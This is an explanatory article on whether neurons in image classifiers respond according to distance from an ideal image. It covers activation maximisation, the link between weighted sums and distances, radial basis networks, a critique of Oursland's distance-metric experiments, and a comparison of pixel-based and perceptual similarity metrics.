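# Whether neurons in image classifiers respond to distance from an ideal stimulus

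## The claim that a neuron measures closeness to an ideal image

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "bell pepper" or "school bus". It is usually an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple numerical units whose settings a training procedure adjusts using labelled pictures. To find out what a single unit, or neuron, contributes, researchers look for the pictures that make it respond most strongly and describe it by what those pictures have in common. If they all show dog fur, researchers call it a fur neuron. One could then take a stronger response to mean that a picture is closer to a perfect picture of fur. The distance claim is that, in general, a neuron's response is a decreasing function of the image's distance from an ideal image.

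### What a neuron computes

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from several inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function. This function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. With ReLU, the activation is a = max(0, w·h + b), where h is the list of inputs, w the weights and b the bias.

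In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a small example without a bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a weighted sum of 0.666, which is its activation. For the same inputs, a neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a weighted sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero, as it would for any negative sum.

The first layer of neurons receives the pixels, and each later layer receives the activations of an earlier one. A neuron deep in the network therefore computes a weighted sum of other neurons' activations, not of the pixels, and its response can depend on the pixels in a far more complicated way than a weighted sum.

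A convolutional network, the usual design for images, slides the same set of weights across the picture to produce a grid of activations called a channel. Some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, as Feucht and Bau note, while others use the word for one position in it. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* also counts the average over a channel as a unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on how to picture what neurons respond to, uses "neuron" for a single position in a channel. This sense suits the distance claim best because one channel at one position gives one number per image.

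A neuron at one position may depend on only a patch of the image, called its receptive field. Changes outside the patch don't affect its activation, so its ideal image can only be an ideal patch. In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, the neuroscientists Wang and Ponce (2022) mask each image to the receptive field before they measure the distance between images.

Researchers find a neuron's preferred images in two ways. The first is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most, often the top nine. This is simple, but the results are ambiguous. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The second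 way, activation maximisation, creates an image from scratch. The computer starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats. The target is x* = arg max a(x), the image x with the highest activation a(x). An unrestricted search often ends in high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable, so practitioners usually subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximise a(x) − R(x). According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), hand-designed penalties may introduce their own biases.

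### The claim and its four premises

The distance claim needs one more ingredient, a metric d. A metric gives the distance between any two images. It is zero between an image and itself, positive between different images and the same in both directions, and a detour through a third image never makes the trip shorter. The claim is then

a(x) = g(d(x, x*)), with g decreasing.

Wang and Ponce describe a neuron's response as a "tuning landscape", a height over the space of all possible images. If the distance claim is true, that landscape is a single hill with its summit at x*, and every contour is a sphere around x*. This is a strong claim. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues use takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers per image. For an output neuron of that network, the claim implies that those numbers affect the response only through the image's distance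 from x*.

Four premises go into the formula:

1. A best image exists. Wang and Ponce derive this from the extreme value theorem: activation varies continuously with the image, and pixel values have upper and lower limits, so some image must reach the maximum. The theorem does not promise that this image looks like anything. The limits on the pixels matter too, because without them a weighted sum with a positive value could grow for ever as the picture's contrast increased.

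2. The best image is unique. Only x* lies at distance zero from x*, so if g strictly decreases from there, every other image must score lower. Two different images that share the top score are enough to refute the claim.

3. The response falls steadily with distance. No move away from x* may raise it, and two images equally far from x* must get the same response, in whatever direction they differ from it. Under ordinary distances, where one can always edge a little closer to x*, this rules out a second, lower summit as well. The ReLU forces one concession, since an activation of zero cannot fall any further and g has to run flat from there on.

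4. The metric can be specified independently of the neuron. Otherwise the claim is empty. Take any neuron with a single best image, and define the distance between two images as the difference between their activations, plus a small fixed amount whenever the images are not identical. This rule meets every condition on a metric, and the activation falls with distance from x* by construction, whatever the neuron does. To assert anything, one has to name d first, whether as a difference between pixels or as some model of human judgements of similarity, and only then look at the activations.

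Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with this one. The weaker of the two is that a strong response indicates a feature, so when the fur neuron responds strongly, there is probably fur in the picture. This claim requires no ideal image or distance metric, and it allows any number of images to be equally good. It does not imply that a picture producing half the maximum activation is closer to anything than a picture producing a quarter of it.

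The other weaker claim applies the formula only near a peak. Wang and Ponce describe units in the higher layers of a classifier this way, as radial basis functions (functions that depend only on distance from a centre) locally but not globally. Such a neuron may have many peaks, and an arbitrary photograph may be far from all of them, in which case the claim doesn't apply.

### From frog retina to feature visualisation

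The practice of describing a nerve cell by its best stimulus comes from neuroscience. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a study of the nerve fibres that leave the frog's retina. In a passage reprinted on the web page *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, they named the quality that excites a fibre most and took the fibre's response as the amount of that quality in the stimulus. One type of fibre responded best when a small dark object entered its field, stopped and then moved about intermittently, and they were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers". The amount of a quality can always increase, so it is not the same as closeness to an ideal stimulus, which is greatest at the ideal itself.

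In the same period David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle and position. Nguyen and colleagues start their history of the "preferred stimulus" with this experiment.

The meaning of an intermediate response was already an open question. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, proposed that a graded response may signal how certain it is that the cell's trigger feature is present. His example was a cell that responds to an increase in light. He calculated how probable the observed catch of light would be if the light had not increased, then took the negative logarithm of that probability, so a less likely catch meant greater certainty that the light had increased. Recordings from cat retina partly resembled his calculated curves,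 though the real responses levelled off at about 100 impulses per second. Certainty in Barlow's calculation differs from closeness to an ideal because it always increases with the brightness of the flash, so there is no ideal brightness beyond which it would fall.

Barlow's neuron doctrine of 1972 gave single cells a larger role in explaining perception. *The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry* (2013) credits it with prompting physiologists to look for individual neurons or groups of neurons whose firing correlates with specific percepts. Rolls (2000) cites it for the idea that the firing of one or a few "grandmother" cells might represent an object. This idea concerns which cells carry the information and does not specify how a cell's response declines as the stimulus changes.

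The distance claim does appear in sensory physiology, for stimuli that vary along one dimension. In *Sense and the Single Neuron*, Parker and Newsome (1998) define a tuned neuron as one that responds most to a preferred value, or a narrow range of values, and whose response declines monotonically as the stimulus departs from it. Their examples include auditory nerve fibres tuned to sound frequency and visual neurons tuned to the angle of a line. All four premises are easy to accept in these cases. The experimenter chooses the axis beforehand and measures distance along it in hertz or degrees, which do not depend on the cell, whereas whole images come with no such axis.

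Dumitru Erhan and colleagues extended the search for preferred stimuli to artificial networks in 2009 by introducing activation maximisation. As Feucht and Bau present it, the method looks for the input that most activates a neuron among all inputs of one fixed overall size, so the search can't succeed simply by increasing the contrast. On a network that reads handwritten digits, it produced lines and curves in particular positions for neurons in early layers, and entire digits for neurons in late layers. Much of the later work aimed to make the images legible. *Feature Visualization* lists the main steps as penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels and small random shifts of the image during the search, both in 2015, and separate networks that generate natural-looking images, in 2016. These steps improved the pictures of x* but did not test how the response changes between x*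 and an ordinary photograph.

### Who holds the claim today

Few researchers commit to all four premises, and several whose wording comes close hold a weaker view. Wang and Ponce write that neurons and units learn useful features and "signal distances to these features". This is nearly the distance claim, but it refers to more than one feature, and they offer it in their discussion as a likely explanation of why most image changes that leave a response constant have no simple name. They conclude that a single radial basis function does not describe the landscape as a whole.

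*Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) makes the boldest general claim, arguing that networks "fundamentally learn distance features" that measure similarity to learned prototypes. It belongs to a line of work that reverses the usual interpretation of activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024) contrasts the usual intensity interpretation, in which a larger activation means that more of a feature is present, with a distance interpretation, in which a smaller activation means that the input is closer to a prototype and zero is the best match. The next layer's weights can convert one into the other by flipping the sign, so the reversal matters less than it seems to.

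*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) adopts the distance reading, but it treats the prototype of a ReLU neuron as the entire half of the input space in which the neuron outputs zero. That region contains infinitely many inputs that have nothing in common except the zero output, and none of them is the ideal. The paper also states that the network performs the same operations under either reading. It therefore does not support the idea that a high activation means closeness to a particular image. The Mahalanobis paper does mention a function, y = exp(−x²), that would convert a distance into a score that peaks at the prototype, but only among its suggestions for future work.

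*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) places Erhan, Zeiler and Fergus, Yosinski and Olah, who popularised feature visualisation, in the intensity tradition. That seems right, since *Feature Visualization* itself warns that a genuine example may show only one "facet" of what a neuron responds to, which is hard to reconcile with a single ideal image. This literature can fairly be said to claim only that strong responses indicate features.

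Neuroscientists still describe neurons' responses in terms of similarity, but in a different way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, ranks 1.2 million photographs by the response that a computer model of each neuron predicts, and examines both the top and the bottom of the ranking. It includes the bottom because many of these neurons have a raised baseline firing rate and respond in a graded way to both preferred features and non-preferred ones, which suppress their firing. Closeness to a single best image would not account for this suppression.

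### What depends on the claim

If the distance claim held, a picture of x* and the curve g would completely describe a neuron. Anyone could predict the neuron's response to a new photograph by measuring the photograph's distance from x* and reading the response off the curve. If the claim fails, a picture of x* is evidence only about the neuron's strongest responses, and its responses to ordinary images are still unknown.

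*Feature Visualization* gives an example of how a single optimised image can mislead readers about what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on photographs, activation maximisation produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, somewhat like the top of a dog's head. If the neuron measured closeness to an ideal image, pictures that looked more like this one should activate it more strongly. But when the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, one had edges that curved upwards, and what they shared was mostly the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon also activated the neuron, because the spoon's colour and texture were similar enough to dog fur.

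The gap between an optimised image and a natural one can be wide even when the subject of the optimised image seems clear. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a model that predicts human brain activity, not to a classifier, and targets a region that responds to faces. The optimised image activated the modelled region roughly four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that the model is not treating this image as a face in any everyday sense. If activation measured closeness to an ideal face, a photograph of a real face would be much further from the ideal than a synthetic pattern is.

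## When a weighted sum measures distance and when it does not

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a ReLU. Simple algebra relates the weighted sum to a distance, although the formula does not contain one explicitly. The input x is the image itself for a first-layer neuron and earlier activations for a later one. The weights w and the input x are lists of equal size, so both are points in the same space, and we can measure the distance between them.

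The squared distance between x and w is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For each entry, (xᵢ − wᵢ)² = xᵢ² + wᵢ² − 2wᵢxᵢ, and adding these up gives

|x − w|² = |x|² + |w|² − 2 w·x,

where |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Solving for the weighted sum gives

w·x = (|x|² + |w|² − |x − w|²) / 2.

The weights stay fixed after training, so |w|² is a constant. If every input also has the same length, distance is the only quantity on the right that can change, and a higher weighted sum always means a shorter distance to w. If the inputs differ in length, a long input can produce a high weighted sum even when it is far from w.

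The table compares two units built from the template t = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. One is a neuron whose weights equal t, and the other is a unit whose response is a bell curve of the input's distance d from t.

| Input | Coordinates | Distance from t | Weighted sum | Bell curve, exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2t | (1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| t + (0.8, −0.6) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
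| Origin | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |

The last three inputs are equally far from the template, but their weighted sums are 2, 1 and 0. The template's weighted sum is half that of the doubled template and equal to that of a point one unit to its side.

On the unit circle, where every input has length 1, the disagreement disappears and the response is 1 − d²/2, where d is the input's distance from t. The input (1, 0) has a squared distance of 0.8 and a response of 0.6, while the point directly opposite t, at distance 2, has a response of −1. A ReLU would set the response to zero for every input more than about 1.41 from t, but up to that distance the neuron would still satisfy the distance claim exactly.

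Even when all inputs have the same length, the weights give only the direction of the ideal input. Ranking those inputs by their distance from w, 2w or a tenth of w produces the same order, so the length of the ideal has to come from the inputs. Erhan's version of activation maximisation searches among inputs of one fixed length, so for a first-layer neuron it returns the weights rescaled to that length.

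A weighted sum measures distance from the highest-scoring image when all images have the same length, but limiting pixel values to a range does not guarantee this. If two pixels can each take any value from 0 to 1, the weights (0.6, 0.8) give their highest sum, 1.4, at (1, 1). The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from that image but score 0.6 and 0.8. Photographs have limited pixel values but differ in length, since changing the contrast alone changes the length.

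For some networks, all inputs have the same length. Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, give the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It received seven characters at a time, each represented by a group of 29 inputs of which exactly one was 1 and the rest were 0. Every input to NETtalk therefore had a squared length of 7, so the weighted sum in each first-layer neuron was larger for inputs closer to that neuron's weights.

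The input's length also drops out when one compares several neurons on a single input, because |x|² is the same for all of them. If each neuron has a bias of −|w|²/2, the neuron with the highest total has the weights nearest to the input. A layer can thus choose the nearest of several templates, stored as its neurons' weights, even though none of those neurons ranks different images by distance. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) uses this cancellation to interpret attention, which scores a "query" vector against several "key" vectors by weighted sums. The query's length cancels when the network normalises the scores, but the keys' lengths do not, so the nearest key is guaranteed to score highest only when all the keys are equally long.

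### Flat planes and spheres

A weighted sum and a radial basis function have different level sets, the groups of inputs that produce the same response. For a weighted sum, they are flat planes at right angles to w (straight lines if each input has only two components). For a radial basis function, they are spheres around the centre. The two kinds of unit can agree when all inputs have the same length, because those inputs lie on a sphere around the origin, and a plane at right angles to w cuts that sphere in a circle whose points are all equally far from w.

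A ReLU or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends) cannot bend the planes. The tutorial *Understanding neurons using response geometry* explains that a function of the weighted sum alone can only change the spacing between the planes or set the response to zero in part of the space.

The tutorial illustrates the consequence with two neurons that share the same preferred image. It starts from a version of that image and adds more and more of a noise pattern at right angles to it. The neuron with flat level sets keeps the same response as the noise increases, while the response falls in the neuron whose level sets curve away from the origin. The second neuron's response therefore contains more information about closeness to the preferred image, although a picture of the preferred image would be the same for both.

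### Units that compute a distance

In a radial basis network, each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) stores a centre t, computes the input's distance from it and passes that distance through a fixed function, often the bell-shaped Gaussian. A Gaussian hidden unit therefore responds by design to distance from an ideal stimulus, which is its centre. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' responses. In the original design, each training example served as a centre. Later versions used fewer centres and moved them during training.

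In 1990 Tomaso Poggio and Federico Girosi generalised these networks to what they called hyper basis functions. As Maruyama and colleagues set out, the generalised network replaces ordinary distance with a weighted one,

|x − t|²_W = (x − t)ᵀ WᵀW (x − t).

The formula multiplies the difference between the input and the centre t by a matrix W and takes the squared length of the result. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5. A step of one unit away from t counts as 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so a Gaussian response falls from 1 to 0.02 along the first axis but only to 0.78 along the second. The level sets become ellipses that are longest in the direction where the response changes least.

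Training adjusts W and the centres together to reduce the network's errors, so two inputs count as similar if they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. W therefore defines exactly what "task-relevant similarity" means here, a phrase people often use loosely when describing what neurons respond to.

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, has the same form. It measures each direction in standard deviations, so its weights come from the spread of the data. If a cloud of points has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a step of 5 is half a standard deviation along the first axis and five standard deviations along the second.

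Such a learned metric can satisfy the fourth premise, that one can specify the metric independently of the neuron. All the hidden units share one W, so one can read it from the network's parameters and then predict how any unit will respond to a new image. The second premise, that the ideal is unique, fails if W assigns a weight of zero to some direction. Moving an input in that direction then leaves its distance from the ideal unchanged, so infinitely many inputs produce the best response. The metric is also very large for images. With 154,587 numbers per image, as in the classifier of Nguyen and colleagues, a W with a weight for every pair of directions has about 12 billion independent entries.

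A learned metric can also collapse. Oursland considers training without labels, where the only aim is for each input to lie close to some prototype. The easiest solution is to shrink W to zero, which puts every input at distance zero from every prototype. Adding −log|det W| to the loss prevents this, since the term grows without limit as W shrinks to zero.

Ordinary classifiers have no W to inspect, but researchers can still measure weighted distances among their activations. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on a method that detects images unlike the training data by computing the Mahalanobis distance between a classifier's next-to-last-layer activations and the average activations for each class. Müller and Hein refine this method by first rescaling each activation vector to length 1, which makes the classes fit the statistical assumptions better. These distances combine all the neurons in the layer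 with statistics from the training set, so they do not imply that any one neuron computes a distance.

One can also define a metric on images from how far apart the network places two nearly identical images. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* that extremely wide networks with random weights induce highly symmetric metrics, and that training breaks the symmetry. Training therefore produces something like Poggio and Girosi's learned metric in an ordinary network, but again the metric is a property of a whole set of neurons, not of a single one.

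When all inputs have length 1, w·x depends only on the distance from x to a fixed centre on the unit sphere, so a sigmoid neuron's response, the sigmoid of w·x + b, does too. Maruyama and colleagues wrote this response as a radial function whose shape depends on C = exp(−(b + |w|)). When C is 1 or more, the function closely resembles a Gaussian, but this requires a bias so negative that even the best possible input produces at most half the sigmoid's maximum. When C is much smaller, the function has a broad, nearly flat top, and inputs at quite different distances from the centre get almost the same response.

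Maruyama and colleagues then trained small networks on five simple curves, with inputs placed on a half-circle so that their lengths were equal. Some of the trained neurons had a C far below 1. These neurons strictly satisfied the distance claim, since their response still fell with distance, but a high response indicated only that the input was somewhere on the plateau. They found no simple way to extend the result to inputs of unequal length.

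### How stacking creates a peak

A single weighted sum cannot peak in the middle of its range. Along any straight line through its input space it rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, and a ReLU only adds a flat stretch at zero. Two layers are enough to remove this limitation. Take one input number x and three first-layer neurons that compute relu(x), relu(x − 1) and relu(x − 2). A second-layer neuron with weights 1, −2 and 1 computes

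relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2).

The result rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The second term then makes it fall linearly to 0 at x = 2, and the third term keeps it at 0 after that, so the graph is a tent with its top at x = 1. The second-layer neuron is still a weighted sum that increases with its first and third inputs and decreases with its second. It is non-monotonic only in x. A neuron deep in a classifier can likewise be monotonic in the activations it receives and peaked as a function of the image.

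The tent satisfies the distance claim exactly, since its height is 1 minus the distance from x = 1 until it reaches zero. Other weights can produce shapes that do not. For example, relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 2 relu(x − 1.5) also peaks at x = 1 but falls twice as fast as it rises, so inputs of 0.5 and 1.5, which are equally far from the peak, get responses of 0.5 and 0. Three more first-layer neurons can also add a second tent of the same height elsewhere. Depth therefore allows an interior peak but does not guarantee that it is symmetrical or unique.

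With two input numbers, x and y, whether a neuron satisfies the claim also depends on the metric. A neuron that adds one tent for x and one for y, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU has the response max(0, 1 − |x − 1| − |y − 1|), which peaks at 1 at the point (1, 1). The response falls steadily to 0 with "city-block" distance from the peak, the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, but not with straight-line distance. The point (1.5, 1.5) is 0.71 from the peak in a straight line and gets a response of 0, while (1.8, 1) is farther away, at 0.8, but gets 0.2.

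### Small activations as a sign of closeness

Alan Oursland, an independent researcher, developed the distance interpretation, in which a smaller activation means a closer match, in a series of papers. The first, *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, is purely theoretical. It considers a neuron that takes the absolute value of its total instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose the data form a cloud with centre μ, and that v is a direction in which the cloud has variance λ. The distance of an input from the centre along v, in standard deviations, is

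|v·(x − μ)| / √λ.

Setting w = v/√λ and b = −w·μ turns this into |w·x + b|, which is what the neuron computes. An activation of zero then means the input matches the centre along v, and larger activations mean greater deviation from it. ReLU networks can compute the same quantity with two neurons, because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z).

The algebra is correct, but it covers only one direction. With the weights (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and a bias of −1, the neuron outputs zero at the template t, at t + (0.8, −0.6), and at a point a thousand times further along the same line. Any point on that line could serve as μ. Determining a single centre requires as many neurons as there are dimensions, with weights that form an invertible matrix W. The sum of their squared totals is then a squared weighted distance from one point, the same quantity that a hyper basis unit computes. So a layer can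 encode the distance from a prototype, with each neuron supplying one coordinate of the difference.

In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland ran experiments to test which reading fits trained networks. He trained networks with a single hidden layer of either ReLU or absolute-value neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The ReLU networks reached 98.33% accuracy on the training images and 95.61% on the test images, while the absolute-value networks reached 99.99% and 95.29%. He then altered the hidden neurons' totals just before the activation function and, without retraining, measured accuracy on the training images again.

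He disturbed large activations by either multiplying all the totals by a common factor or capping them. To disturb small ones, he shifted the totals by a percentage of each neuron's range, which moves the boundary where the total is zero.

| Change to the hidden neurons | ReLU accuracy | Absolute-value accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Totals multiplied by 10 | 98.33% | 99.99% |
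| Totals reduced to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Totals reduced to 1% | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Cap at 50% of maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Cap at 10% of maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shift of −10% | 96.55% | 86.25% |
| Shift of +25% | 81.60% | 23.43% |

Oursland concluded that the networks rely on distances, because they tolerated large changes of scale but broke down under fairly small shifts. But the scaling test cannot distinguish between the two readings. Multiplying every total by 10 multiplies every ReLU or absolute-value activation by 10, and so multiplies each class's score by 10 apart from its bias. The highest-scoring class therefore nearly always stays the same, whatever the activations represent. At a scale of 1%, the output layer's biases outweigh the evidence from the image, which would also explain the drop that Oursland found hard to account for.

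The shift test has a similar weakness. Raising a neuron's activation by a fixed amount adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which favours some digits over others regardless of what the image shows. This would also harm the performance of a network in which large activations indicate that a feature is present.

Capping is the more informative test because it erases differences among the largest activations, and the ReLU networks barely depended on those differences. But the cap was a percentage of a neuron's maximum over the data, so it changes few activations if few come near that maximum. In the absolute-value networks, Oursland also applied the cap before the activation function, so it limited only positive totals, and large negative totals still became large activations.

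In the main text, Oursland describes the effects of moderate scaling as insignificant, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for the ReLU networks at 10% and 25% of the original scale. He also concedes that he could not rule out the intensity reading, because nobody has defined it precisely.

### Forcing a network to use one reading

In *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland built the two readings into the output layer. The standard training objective rewards a network when the correct class has the highest final score. He added a second ReLU or absolute value after the output layer, so that the correct digit needed a large activation. In other versions, he then flipped the sign, so that it needed an activation near zero. He also designed a layer called OffsetL2, which learns one reference point for each class and outputs a weighted distance from it, with one weight per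 coordinate, as in a hyper basis unit. All the networks had 128 hidden neurons, and the table lists average test accuracy on MNIST over 20 runs.

| Output layer | Correct digit needs | ReLU network | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | Highest score | 96.62% | 95.87% |
| Second activation function | Large activation | 56.31% | 95.95% |
| The same, sign flipped | Small activation | 96.46% | 92.25% |
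| OffsetL2 | Large distance | 97.33% | 97.61% |
| OffsetL2, sign flipped | Small distance | 97.36% | 97.56% |

The sign-flipped versions do clearly better in only one comparison, the ReLU networks without OffsetL2. Among the absolute-value networks, the unflipped versions do better, and with OffsetL2 the difference disappears. If networks were biased toward representing closeness by small activations, the sign-flipped versions should do better in every comparison. A network that identifies a 7 by its distance from some "anti-7" point does as well as one that identifies it by closeness to a 7.

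The paper gives a simpler explanation for the collapse of one ReLU version. Each output neuron should be active for its own digit, about 10% of the images, and inactive for the other 90%. Training pushed the totals so far down that a third of the output neurons never became active, and a ReLU neuron that is always at zero can no longer learn. Flipping the sign reverses the proportions and removes the problem, which comes from training ReLU neurons on unbalanced targets. It does not arise in ordinary classifiers because they have no ReLU after the output layer.

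The accuracies need caution because the paper prints the same figure for each of its first six designs after 5,000 rounds of training as after 50,000, and its discussion gives different numbers, such as 47.20% for the design that collapsed. Both sets of numbers show the same pattern. OffsetL2's advantage of about one or two percentage points is also hard to interpret, because its layer has two adjustable numbers for every hidden neuron and class, while an ordinary output layer has one.

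Oursland can redescribe any result that seems to show that a large activation means a close match. If a neuron responds strongly to the digit 3, he reads the response as a large distance from all the other digits. Both readings predict the same activations, so no experiment on the activations could decide between them. Oursland accepts in his later paper that the computation is the same under either reading. He also treats a classifier's final scores there as negative distances, so that a higher score means a closer match, as is usual for output neurons.

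None of the three earlier papers appears to have passed a journal's peer review. Oursland posted *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* in December 2024 as a preprint on Qeios, a platform that publishes open reviews. In *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, one reviewer, Valle (2025), found the topic intriguing but asked for more mathematical rigour, including a clearer definition of "distance metric" and a clearer account of how it relates to the three kinds of disturbance. He also noted that the paper's formula implies 784 hidden neurons while the code has 128, and he doubted that results from one hidden layer could support broad conclusions about modern networks.

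That doubt seems justified. The algebra holds for a layer of any size in any network, so a large classifier could in principle represent closeness by small activations. But the experiments used small networks and centred grey digits that fall into ten compact clusters, and Oursland suspects that this clustering influenced some of his results. In a photograph classifier, a deep neuron's inputs are already nonlinear functions of the image, with peaks and plateaus, and a total near zero could arise from many unrelated images. A direct test would collect the images that bring a neuron's total close to zero and check whether they share something that images with large positive or negative totals lack. None of the three papers reports that test on a large classifier.

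## Which measure of similarity the claim relies on

An ordinary classifier has no built-in measure of distance between two images. Anyone who claims that one of its neurons responds to distance from an ideal stimulus must therefore choose a metric, and if any metric is allowed, the claim is true of almost any neuron.

### A metric that fits every neuron

The fourth premise guards against a metric built from the neuron's own responses, such as

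d(x, y) = |f(x) − f(y)|.

If the distance d between two images is the absolute difference between neuron f's responses to them, and f responds most strongly to x*, then f(x) = f(x*) − d(x, x*), even if the responses are random numbers. This d is a pseudometric, because two different images with the same response are at distance zero, but adding a small constant to the distance between different images makes it a metric. If any metric is allowed, only a tie for the highest response, which violates the second premise, can refute the claim.

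A metric defined by a neuron's own responses can't predict them, because finding a new image's distance from the ideal stimulus x* requires running the neuron on that image first. To make the claim testable, researchers can choose the metric before looking at the neuron, require the same metric to work for many neurons, or fit the metric to some of a neuron's responses and use it to predict others.

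Requiring neurons to share a metric is a weaker condition than it seems. If all distances between different images lie between 1 and 2, going through a third image is never shorter than going directly, because the two steps add up to at least 2. The distance from each ordinary photograph to each neuron's ideal image can therefore take any value in that range, so a single metric can fit a thousand neurons at once.

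Neurons' responses can conflict with a shared metric only when the images being compared are the neurons' ideal images. Suppose neuron A responds more to B's ideal than to C's, B more to C's than to A's, and C more to A's than to B's. Then the distance between A's and B's ideals must be shorter than the distance between A's and C's, which must be shorter than the distance between B's and C's, which must be shorter than the distance between A's and B's. This is impossible. Apart from ruling out such cycles, a shared metric constrains the responses little unless it also has a simple form with few adjustable parameters.

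### Pixels and angles

The simplest metric to fix in advance is pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. Under this metric, similar-looking images can be far apart. Take an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, while replacing them with uniform grey changes every pixel by only 0.5. The grey image is half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are, so a neuron that detects stripes wherever they fall violates the distance claim under this metric.

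A tiny change in pixels can also greatly change a network's response. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changes too small for people to see can make a network misclassify an image. A neuron that reacts to such a change must either have an extremely steep response curve or depend on something other than pixel distance.

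Another option is to compare only the angle between an input and a neuron's weights. A weighted sum is the product of two lengths and the cosine of that angle:

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ.

The angle θ measures how well the input's pattern matches the weights. Dividing the weighted sum by |x| removes the effect of the input's length, so the result depends only on the angle.

The usual score is the cosine, but the corresponding distance, 1 − cos θ, is not quite a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For inputs at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, while the two shorter steps add up to only 0.59. The angle θ does satisfy the triangle inequality and ranks inputs in the same order. The distance claim depends only on that order, so the violation does not affect it.

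### Metrics fitted to human judgements

Perceptual metrics compare the activations that two images produce in a trained network. Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced one such metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), in 2018. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. LPIPS runs both images through a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG and measures the distance between their activation grids at several layers. It then scales those distances by learned weights and combines them into one number.

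DreamSim, from 2023, uses several newer networks trained on larger datasets. According to *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, its similarity score is the cosine between two images' representations in these networks. Its developers took networks trained on general tasks, such as matching images to captions, and adjusted them to agree with people's judgements of which images look alike.

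Both metrics exist before anyone examines a particular neuron, so they can satisfy the fourth premise of the distance claim. But they are not fully independent of the networks under study. The AlexNet version of LPIPS uses activations from AlexNet, so testing an AlexNet neuron with it is partly circular. The problem is milder for other classifiers but still present because, as Klindt and colleagues note, networks trained on similar tasks tend to develop similar representations. LPIPS might then predict a neuron's response because AlexNet contains a similar neuron, even if neither neuron measures distance from an ideal stimulus.

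### Distances from a network's own layers

The kind of metric that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied, based on how far apart a network places two nearly identical images, can be calculated for any layer. A small change ε to the pixels changes the layer's activations by approximately Jε, where J is the table of derivatives of each activation with respect to each pixel. The squared distance between the old and new activations is then approximately

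|Jε|² = εᵀ JᵀJ ε.

The matrix JᵀJ assigns a length to every small change in the image. Feather and colleagues derive this matrix by assuming that Gaussian noise of equal strength is added to every activation. The length then measures how well an ideal observer could detect the change from the noisy activations.

For example, suppose a layer's two neurons compute 3p₁ and p₂ from pixels p₁ and p₂. Raising p₁ by 0.1 counts as a step of 0.3, while raising p₂ by the same amount counts as 0.1. Near another image, where the first neuron's ReLU outputs zero, small changes to p₁ have zero length. The metric thus varies from image to image, and the distance between two very different images is the sum of small steps along the shortest path between them.

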